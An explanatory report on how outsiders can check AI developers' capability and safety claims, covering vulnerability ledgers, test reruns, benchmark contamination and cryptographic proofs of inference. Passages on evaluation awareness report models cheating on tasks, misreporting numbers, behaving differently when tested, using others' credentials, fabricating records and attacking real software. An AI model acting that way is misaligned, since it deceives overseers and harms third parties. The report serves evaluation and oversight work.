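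This evidence was public, but most of it came from organisations with private access. On a benchmark called ExploitBench, Epoch AI could download complete runs for every other model, but for the April version of Mythos Preview it had only the average results on a website. Other scores came from developers' own reports and from charts by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested the model itself. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview completed one of these in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it. Epoch AI had to leave this result out of its index because the institute had not published the average score.

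The evidence on *finding* flaws was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, so people were searching much harder, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The start-up AISLE says even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that its advantage over earlier models probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

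### Counting fixes in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. The figures for November 2, 2026 come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026), except for the last row. The count in that row, of ledger entries marked "fixed", comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

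| Stage | Findings | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 | Anthropic |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | Anthropic and the firms |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | Anthropic and the firms |
| Reported to maintainers, who look after the software | 5,087 | Anthropic, and each maintainer for their own project |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 629 | Anthropic, and the public for flaws it has named |
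| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 | Anyone |

VulnCheck, a security company, called the 217 fixes "a staggering failure" and noted that only 15 of them had been added to the ledger since early September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) lists another 4,866 entries as reported to maintainers and 193 as not yet reported. The remaining entries are 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic withdrew.

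Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's numbers with the dashboard and found the numbers accurate but VulnCheck's interpretation harsh. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied, so 629 is the better estimate of how many flaws people have repaired. But a sceptical reader has good reason to start from 217, the number of fixes the public can examine through the ledger. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article by advertising its own products.

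VulnCheck's independent count is more favorable to Anthropic than its headline. VulnCheck searched public vulnerability records, security advisories and changes to the Linux kernel, and traced the discovery of 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. Attackers had used only two of them. That is some evidence against the more alarming predictions about Mythos, though maintainers usually patch a flaw before anyone publishes it, which is meant to prevent such attacks.

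The dashboard's "true positive rate" of 94.2% is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed, and they had reviewed only about 17% of the candidates. Anthropic prioritises the most serious findings for its reports to maintainers, so the reviewed findings may not resemble the rest. The rate also includes real bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that the maintainer does not intend to fix. Maintainers who receive unreviewed reports may see quite a different rate. At curl, 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic turned out not to be vulnerabilities.

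### Publishing a hash first and the flaw later

Publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic first publishes a *commitment*, a short code, or hash, computed from the document that describes the flaw. Once the document is released, anyone can use the hash to check that it has not been changed. In April, Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes for items such as browser exploits, flaws in cryptography libraries and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. They promised to replace each hash with a link to its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. As of July 17 they had not replaced any of the 15, but they were not necessarily late, because the deadline for a flaw reported on the day they published the hashes was August 20.

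Anthropic has published original files for hashes in the ledger it launched in May. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the ledger at first shows only a hash and a date. Once Anthropic has told the maintainer, it adds the status and severity. When the agreed period of secrecy ends, it names the project and publishes the original file. Anyone can then compute the file's hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

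Opened entries have already given outsiders grounds to question Anthropic's account. In June VulnCheck found several cases in which a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report to the maintainer. The maintainer may have found the flaw independently, or another researcher may have found it first, as AISLE had with a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A flaw can be real even if Anthropic was not the first to find it.

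A matching hash proves that Anthropic had the file when the hash became public, but not that a model wrote the file or that the flaw it describes is real. Carlini and colleagues admit that an unopened file could even be empty. The dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so an outsider who wants a firm date needs a copy of the ledger saved at the time.

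A developer could also commit to many files and reveal only the impressive ones. Anthropic reduces this risk by never removing a hash, so readers can count the entries that remain unrevealed. But if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, the public sees only the hash and the date, and cannot find out what went wrong.

### Why safety claims rarely come with evidence like this

The factors, the three-line map and the HAWK code support claims that a model *can* do something. A developer can't publish anything comparable to support a claim that its model *cannot* or *will not* do something, because no finite set of examples can prove such a claim.

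A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases, but to prove that a model is safe, someone would first have to state the claim formally. "This number is the product of those two primes" is easy to write in Lean. It is much harder to formalize "the model gives no meaningful help to someone building a weapon", because what counts as help depends on what the person already knows and can do. A developer might prove something simpler, such as that the model never outputs any phrase on a fixed list. Even if that proof were correct, the model could still explain how to build a weapon in other words.

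Even in software, where exact tests exist, public evidence supports only narrow claims about safety. If an input used to crash a program, anyone can run it on the patched version and confirm that the crash is gone. But nobody can publish an input that shows the program has no flaws left. In curl, for example, Mythos Preview found one flaw after several AI scanners had reportedly searched the code, and by November the maintainers had confirmed six more from Anthropic's later reports.

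## Rerunning a developer's tests from outside

An outsider can check a claim about a rate, such as how often a model complies with harmful requests, by repeating the developer's test. This means getting the same version of the model, reproducing the prompts, tools and settings, running enough trials, grading the responses and comparing the result with the published one. Any step can go wrong, and when the two results differ, it is often hard to tell why.

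### Getting the same model

Most people use commercial models through a paid interface that sends their prompts to the company's computers. Customers choose a model by name, but the company can change what runs under that name. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a newer checkpoint (a saved state of a model) that was still called Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it completed one simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, up from three in April, and a second attack, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten. AISI knew that it had a newer checkpoint, but an ordinary customer may get no notice of such a change and, without a cryptographic proof of which model answered, must take the company's word for it.

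Safeguards can also change which model answers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it added filters that passed some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that about 5% of ordinary requests triggered these filters, but that a very broad range of biology questions did. Someone who ran a biology benchmark on Fable 5 might therefore have been testing Opus 4.8 much of the time. Customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which is awkward for a researcher who wants to keep test questions secret.

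The company also decides what customers may do. It can close the account of a researcher who sends hundreds of requests for help with pathogens, because the researcher looks much like an attacker. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic took measures to stop rivals from using Fable 5 for advanced machine learning relevant to training frontier models. Such measures can also obstruct outsiders who want to test Anthropic's claims about automated AI research.

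Outsiders can't rerun tests on a model that hasn't been released. METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic referred to an internal model, "Model 4". The public got Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz describes as a variant of "Model 3". METR had tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A low score from Mythos 5.2 would therefore not contradict METR's findings.

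### Settings, cost and grading

An outsider with the right model still needs the right software around it. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of investment research, found that the tool harness, which lets a model search for information or run programs, affected performance as much as the model did. Results also depend on how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a model is allowed to use. AISI capped some of its cybersecurity tasks at 2.5 million tokens, although it has used up to 100 million in other experiments. Shah reports that results under the lower limit understate what the models can do.

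*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that outside testers often get much lower scores than developers report, and that developers frequently use nonstandard prompts. A lower score is fairly weak evidence against a claim that a model *can* do something, because the developer may be better at getting good work out of it. A higher rate of harmful answers is more serious, because if the outsider used the product as sold and graded the answers correctly, the model did give those harmful answers.

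A few hundred short prompts cost little to run, but long tasks are expensive. In one AISI test, models had to take control of part of a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra, whose median run took almost 43 hours. At those prices, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 with the newer model and $129,000 with the older one. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so a customer with enough money still could not have reproduced the test.

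The outsider then has to grade the responses by the developer's rule. If ten of 300 responses are borderline refusals, a strict grader will report a failure rate more than three percentage points higher than a lenient grader will.

Researchers often use another AI model as the grader, and it can make mistakes. AISI checked an automated cheating detector against examples people had found by hand, and still treats the detector's counts as lower bounds. People can also be fooled. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) skimmed runs that a grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 and thought the grader was wrong. Closer reading showed that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers its own code used.

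### Nine failures in 300 trials

Suppose a developer reports that its model complies with 1% of harmful requests. An outsider runs 300 trials and counts 9 failures, where a 1% rate would produce 3 on average. If the trials are independent and the true rate is 1%, the probability of exactly *k* failures is

> C(300, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of 300. Adding this up for every *k* from 9 to 300 gives about 0.4%. The outsider's own estimate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4% to 5.6%, so the developer's figure looks too low.

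The 0.4% is the probability of a result at least this bad if the claim is true, not the probability that the claim is true. The calculation also treats the developer's 1% as exact. Suppose the developer also ran only 300 trials and saw 3 failures, making 12 failures across both samples. Even if both were measuring the same rate, 9 or more of the 12 would fall in the outsider's sample about 7% of the time. That is much weaker evidence, which is a good reason for developers to publish the number of trials along with the percentage.

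The trials may not be independent either. If the outsider sent 60 prompts five times each, and two of the prompts produced all nine failures, the result may reflect those two prompts more than the model. Results can also mislead if many people run the test but publish only the surprising ones. If the true rate is 1% and a hundred outsiders each run 300 trials, there is about a 30% chance that at least one will see nine or more failures.

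A rerun of this size can easily miss a real problem. Suppose the outsider objects only after seeing at least 7 failures, which would happen about 3% of the time if the developer's reported rate of 1% were correct. If the true rate is 2%, the outsider will still see fewer than 7 failures about 61% of the time.

Even with no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. A perfect result is therefore consistent with the developer's claim but can't show that the failure rate is much below 1%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the outsider would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, which would cost almost $1.3 million at $429 each.

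### What downloadable weights leave unchecked

Some developers publish their models' weights, which removes several of these obstacles.

| | Paid interface | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The company can change it | Stays the same once downloaded |
| Filters outside the model | The company usually controls them | Absent unless someone adds them |
| Extra training | Only what the company offers | Anyone with the hardware can do it |
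| Inner workings | Hidden | Open to study |
| Ending access | The company can close an account | The company cannot take back the copy |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a good test of how much this helps. OpenAI released it in August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Anyone can remove a downloaded model's refusals by training it further, so before the release OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It then measured whether the model reached the "High" risk level in OpenAI's own safety framework.

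METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of them. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the published account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between a draft and the final paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

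Anyone with enough computing power can now attempt a similar experiment on gpt-oss-120b. But the weights do not come with the data OpenAI used for the dangerous fine-tuning, the detailed description of that data that METR received, or the transcripts METR saw from an earlier trial on another model, o4-mini. An outsider who trains the model on different data may get a different result even if neither OpenAI nor the outsider made a mistake.

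The outsider would also not know what result would count against OpenAI. METR asked for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI first replied that it used a holistic process, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen and registered them. The biology test ProtocolQA seemed especially important, because an earlier OpenAI model close to the "High" level had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on that one. An outsider could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, get an impressive score on ProtocolQA and still be unable to say whether the model had reached OpenAI's "High" threshold.

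Even a clear refutation would come too late to undo the release, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### Published questions and hidden ones

To rerun a test exactly, outsiders need its questions. But once the questions are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or because the questions appear in text collected from the web. A high score may then show only that the model was trained on the answers. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent this, but readers then have to trust whoever keeps them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private evaluators, which hide some or all of the evaluation process.

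The dispute over FrontierMath shows how that trust can fail. Epoch AI created this benchmark from new, unpublished problems contributed by more than 70 mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while general-purpose models solved less than 2%, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). Epoch AI disclosed the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, started a wider argument in January 2025.

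Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising, for which OpenAI would get only the problems. Many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. One LessWrong commenter offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse to put this in writing.

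Readers could not find out whether OpenAI trained on the problems, and none of this shows that it did. A developer with the answers can also gain an advantage without training on them, by scoring several versions of its model on the test and announcing the best one.

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. According to *First Proof* (2026), all but 12 of the FrontierMath problems were still private as of February 2026, and OpenAI still had access to a subset of the problems and solutions. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) describes a newer Epoch AI benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which uses questions that were unsolved when Epoch AI posed them and has a computer check the answers. These questions can be public because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found. *OpenFrontiers* also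 lists benchmarks that keep adding questions from new competitions and papers. Neither unsolved questions nor regularly updated benchmarks help much with checking claims about refusals, because no program can grade refusals reliably.

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, has no fixed questions, so it seemed to avoid the problem. Visitors type in a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. But Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions had scores that differed only by chance, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high.

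Meta also submitted to the leaderboard a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. This version differed substantially from the one Meta released, so the public would have learned little about the released model even from an honest count of the votes.

Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In an experiment, increasing this data's share of the training mix from zero to 70% raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers wanted Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently and limit how many private versions each company could test at once, for example to three. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that its models appeared too rarely, but they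 based their findings on records of about 2 million votes.

Independent testers now publish safety rankings too, and readers have to ask similar questions about them. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks. One measures how often models exploit loopholes to score well, and rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also develops benchmarks with Nvidia, but an Nvidia model still came last in a test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions.

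### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect rerun can mislead if the model recognises the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes findings from the institute's pre-release tests. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

That figure does not show how often the model changed its behaviour as a result. Outsiders can investigate this by changing one detail of a test and running it again. peralice took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and cheating fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and tried only one such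 change on Fable 5.2 because the runs were expensive.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether the models respected warnings they came across while working. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

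The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. The rate was only 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker, perhaps because it took the warning for one of those instructions. When Hsu and Arnesen varied the prompt, just telling the model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially. This may fit with peralice's finding, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

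An outsider could search the transcripts for signs that a model recognized the test, but models do not always write this down. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for recognition directly in its internal activity. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read this activity, on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. The probes could tell test prompts from real ones.

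Anthropic can do this for its own models. It reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Specialists also disagree about the effect of test recognition. Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in recreations of a security incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether better training or test recognition was responsible.

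### How much a clean result is worth

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper from May, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that even well-designed behavioural tests cannot prove that a model has no hidden objectives or does not deceive. A model with a hidden objective that behaves well whenever it is tested produces the same record as a model without one, so more tests of the same kind cannot tell them apart. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has an ability or to measure its bias.

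Test results can be useful evidence without being proof. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that tests can overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour, but still uses them to compare models and detect deterioration. It combines the tests with monitoring of real use and with auditing agents that search hard for failures. According to Infobae, these agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records.

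The disagreement depends on how likely testing is to expose a model with a hidden objective. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and that a thorough test programme would expose such a model half the time. A clean result then lowers the probability from 10% to about 5%. If testing would never expose such a model, the probability stays at 10%, however many tests the model passes. Seth and Sankarapu's argument is strongest in this second case, where concealment is perfect.

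Current models do not conceal all their bad behaviour. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. In the same article, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

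OpenAI's reply works better for OpenAI than for outsiders, who can rerun a fixed test but lack the company's records of real use. Seth and Sankarapu want developers to let outside evaluators examine models' internals. They cite an experiment in which linear probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They say they would substantially revise their position if evaluators routinely found hidden objectives before release without evidence from a model's internals. For now, outsiders can use such probes on models with public weights, but not on models they can reach only through a paid interface.

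## Proving facts about models and data that stay hidden

Outsiders who rerun a test must take some claims on trust, such as which model answered. Many of these claims concern files they aren't allowed to open. Cryptography offers ways to check some claims about such files, including a model's weights.

### Commitments

Commitments, which Anthropic already uses in its ledger of software flaws, are the simplest of these tools. The developer publishes a file's hash, a fixed-length code computed by a public procedure called a *hash function*, which accepts files of any length. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different hash, so once the developer releases the file, readers can detect any change by comparing its hash with the published one.

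A commitment has to be *binding*, meaning the developer cannot later produce a different file with the same hash. Such files must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but the best known general method for finding two that match takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A computer making a billion billion attempts a second would need about ten trillion years.

A commitment should also be *hiding*, so that nobody can work out the contents from the hash. A plain hash often fails at this. Suppose a developer commits to the sentence "We will treat a score of 60% or more as dangerous." A rival who guesses the wording can hash all 101 versions, from 0% to 100%, in less than a second to find the match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random value to the sentence before hashing it. With 256 random bits, the rival would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ values for each version. The developer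 later reveals both the sentence and the random value, and readers hash the two together to check them against the commitment.

OpenAI did not disclose its thresholds for gpt-oss-120b to METR. If it had published a cryptographic commitment to them before testing, it could have kept them secret for as long as it liked and still shown later that it had not changed them.

Evaluators can commit to secret test questions in the same way. An evaluator who commits to each of 400 questions separately could let someone else pick 20 at random, then reveal only those. If 40 of the 400 were badly written, the sample would have a nearly 90% chance of including at least one of them.

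A developer can commit to a model's weights by publishing a hash of them, as easily as it can commit to a sentence. But it never intends to release the weights, so outsiders will never be able to compute the hash themselves. They need another way to check that the model's answers come from those weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. A common classroom example uses two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. The *verifier* is colour-blind and suspects that the balls are the same colour. She holds one in each hand, puts them behind her back, swaps them or not at random, and shows them again. The *prover*, who can see the colours, tells her whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he would have to guess, and his chance of being right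 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she can be confident that the colours differ, but she still does not know which ball is red.

For an AI model, the prover is the company that runs it, and the verifier is a customer, an evaluator or a curious reader. Both know the *public input*, which is the commitment to the weights, the model's architecture (the sequence of calculations it performs), the prompt and the answer. Only the company knows the weights and any random value it used in the commitment. The company proves that it has weights that match the commitment, and that running the model with those weights on this prompt gives this answer.

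The verifier can't simply repeat the calculation, because that would take the weights and a lot of hardware. But checking a calculation can be far cheaper than doing it, even when the answer is not as simple as a pair of prime factors. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose someone says that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Doing the multiplication the ordinary way takes a billion small multiplications. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a shortcut. The verifier picks a random list *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones and checks whether

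> A × (B × r) = C × r

which takes about three million. If C is wrong anywhere, this catches the error at least half the time, and 20 independent rounds will miss it less than once in a million.

Freivalds' verifier can see all three matrices. Zero-knowledge systems combine similar random checks with commitments, so the verifier can test relations among the hidden numbers without seeing them. Such a system must be *complete* (an honest prover can convince the verifier) and *sound* (a dishonest one almost never can), and it must reveal nothing about the weights.

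### Proofs for one person and proofs for everyone

The demonstration with the balls convinces only the person who tosses the coin. If she films it and shows the video to a friend, the friend has no reason to believe it, because she and the prover could have agreed on the swaps beforehand.

Some companies might want a proof that convinces a regulator but not the public. Cryptographers can build one, called a *designated-verifier proof*. In one design, the proof shows that either the statement is true or whoever made the proof knows the verifier's secret key. A regulator that has kept its key safe knows that it did not make the proof, so the statement must be true. A newspaper that gets hold of the same proof cannot rule out that the regulator made it.

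Public verification needs a proof that anyone can check. Such proofs usually come from the *Fiat–Shamir heuristic*, which replaces the verifier's coin toss with a hash function. The prover hashes what it has written so far and treats the result as if the verifier had chosen it at random. It can't pick a convenient challenge and write a false proof to fit, because changing anything it wrote also changes the hash. It can retry many times in the hope of a hash that lets a false proof pass, so designers make the chance of success on each attempt extremely small.

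*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) used this method to produce proofs for a version of a DeepSeek model. The proofs are *zkSNARKs*, a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short, quick to check, and requires no back-and-forth between prover and verifier.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) complained in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that people had to take the test results of commercial models at face value. They proposed that a developer with private weights use zkSNARKs to prove what its model answered on a set of test questions, then package the proofs so that anyone could confirm the result.

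For large language models, these proofs took too long to be practical. Some researchers gave up part of the guarantee to save time. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) presents a protocol about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on one pass through Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model. It acknowledges that its protocols do not offer the same guarantees. Another system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Meta's much larger Llama 4 Maverick.

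### FlashProve

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that makes zkSNARKs for large language models. The company's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at the universities EPFL and MIT and at the cryptography company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

Anthropic also tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Maverick has about 400 billion parameters (weights) but uses only about 17 billion per token. FlashProve takes advantage of this and loads the weights one layer at a time, so it can run on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, in a computer with about 290 GB of additional memory.

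The company first spends about 39 minutes committing to the model. After that, one Nvidia H100 processor makes proofs at about 110 tokens per second. That is more than 5,000 times VerInf's speed on the same model, although the two may have used different hardware. A start-up called Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model, but it has not published its code, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes. Anthropic has published FlashProve's code, and anyone can download Maverick's weights, so outsiders with an H100 can test FlashProve's speed.

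The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and the verifier also downloads the commitment, which is 6.5 MB. Checking the proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor running 24 threads, and the verifier doesn't need the model's weights.

Making the proof takes much more computing than running the model. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve needed about 72 times as much graphics processor time as vLLM, a popular program for running language models, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load that Anthropic tested.

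FlashProve also has limits that matter a good deal for safety tests:

- **Length.** It can handle at most 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, at a time. AISI allowed models 2.5 million tokens for some of its cybersecurity tasks.
- **Type of model.** It works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides their weights but not their architecture, so a company that treats its architecture as a trade secret would have to give that up.
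- **Arithmetic.** FlashProve runs a compressed version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Companies normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds decimals as it goes and can give slightly different results.
- **Choice of words.** The model must always pick its highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. Commercial chatbots usually pick with some randomness.

The last two limits make it difficult to use FlashProve on a company's existing service. Anthropic took 192 replies that the model had produced with ordinary arithmetic and compared them with the whole-number version's choices. None matched at every token, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. The two versions may still behave very similarly, because a single different token prevents a match. But an honest company that tried to prove its ordinary replies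 this way would fail its own check.

FlashProve has a more lenient setting that accepts tokens that score close to the top one. This allows for differences in rounding, but it also lets a dishonest company substitute some text. According to Ticong, passing the lenient check does not establish how the text was generated. An evaluator could avoid the problem by testing the whole-number version, which customers could then ask the company to serve.

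In Anthropic's main benchmark, each proof covered only one generated token, though checking every token of a reply did not measurably change the speed. A valid proof of the first sentence of a reply is no evidence about the rest, so customers need to check which tokens a proof covers.

Anthropic describes FlashProve's code as an unmaintained research artifact and has not announced plans to use it for Claude.

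### Proving the answers to 1,000 questions

Multiple-choice tests suit FlashProve well, because a model can answer each question with a single letter. If a developer wanted to prove its model's answers to 1,000 questions, and each request took up the full 1,024 tokens, the figures would be:

| Step | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to the model | done once | 39 minutes |
| Making the proofs | 1,024,000 tokens ÷ 110 per second | 2.6 hours |
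| Storing the proofs | 1,000 × 18.78 MB | about 19 GB |
| Checking the proofs | 1,000 × 17 seconds | 4.7 hours |

Answering the questions without proofs would take about two minutes of graphics processor time. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, committing to the model and making all the proofs would cost about $10, a small expense for a company that trains large models.

The public could manage its part too. The 4.7 hours is the time needed to check the proofs one after another. A single thread can check a proof in about 21 seconds, and using 24 threads on one proof saves little time. A computer with enough memory could instead check 24 proofs at once and finish them all in about 15 minutes. Readers could also divide the proofs among themselves.

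Proving every output of a commercial service that handles a million requests of this length a day would take about 108 H100s running around the clock, while processing the requests would take only one or two. The proofs would fill about 19 terabytes a day.

A company could instead prove only a random sample of its model's replies. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an auditing method that does this to catch providers that swap in cheaper models or overcharge for tokens, and it slows the service by less than 1%. The provider must not know in advance which replies it will have to prove. FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has replied, so a customer could collect the replies first and then choose which ones the provider must prove.

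Random sampling works well against widespread substitution. If a provider uses the wrong model for 1% of requests, checking 300 at random has about a 95% chance of exposing it. But if the provider switches to a safer model for only ten dangerous prompts in a million requests, the same 300 checks have a 0.3% chance of including any of them. A researcher who cares about dangerous prompts should ask for proof that the claimed model produced the replies to those prompts.

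Anyone who checks a FlashProve proof needs the prompt and the answer. If a test's questions have to stay secret, the evaluator who wrote them can use FlashProve to check it, but the public can't.

### Trusted execution environments

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a sealed area of a processor that can certify which program it ran while hiding the data from the machine's owner. It can keep both the model and the test questions private. To produce the certificate, called an *attestation*, the hardware hashes the software loaded when the enclave starts and signs the hashes with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

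Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to test a private model with private questions when the developer and the auditor do not trust each other. It works like this:

1. The auditor agrees on the test program and questions with a regulator.
2. An enclave starts up from published software and creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a file, but only the enclave can decrypt it. The enclave publishes an attestation that covers its software and the public key.
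3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts and uploads the model, and the auditor does the same with the test.
4. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test. The test program outputs only an overall result, such as a score, so the auditor does not receive the weights and the developer does not receive the questions.
5. The enclave publishes a second attestation in a public log. It links the result to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.
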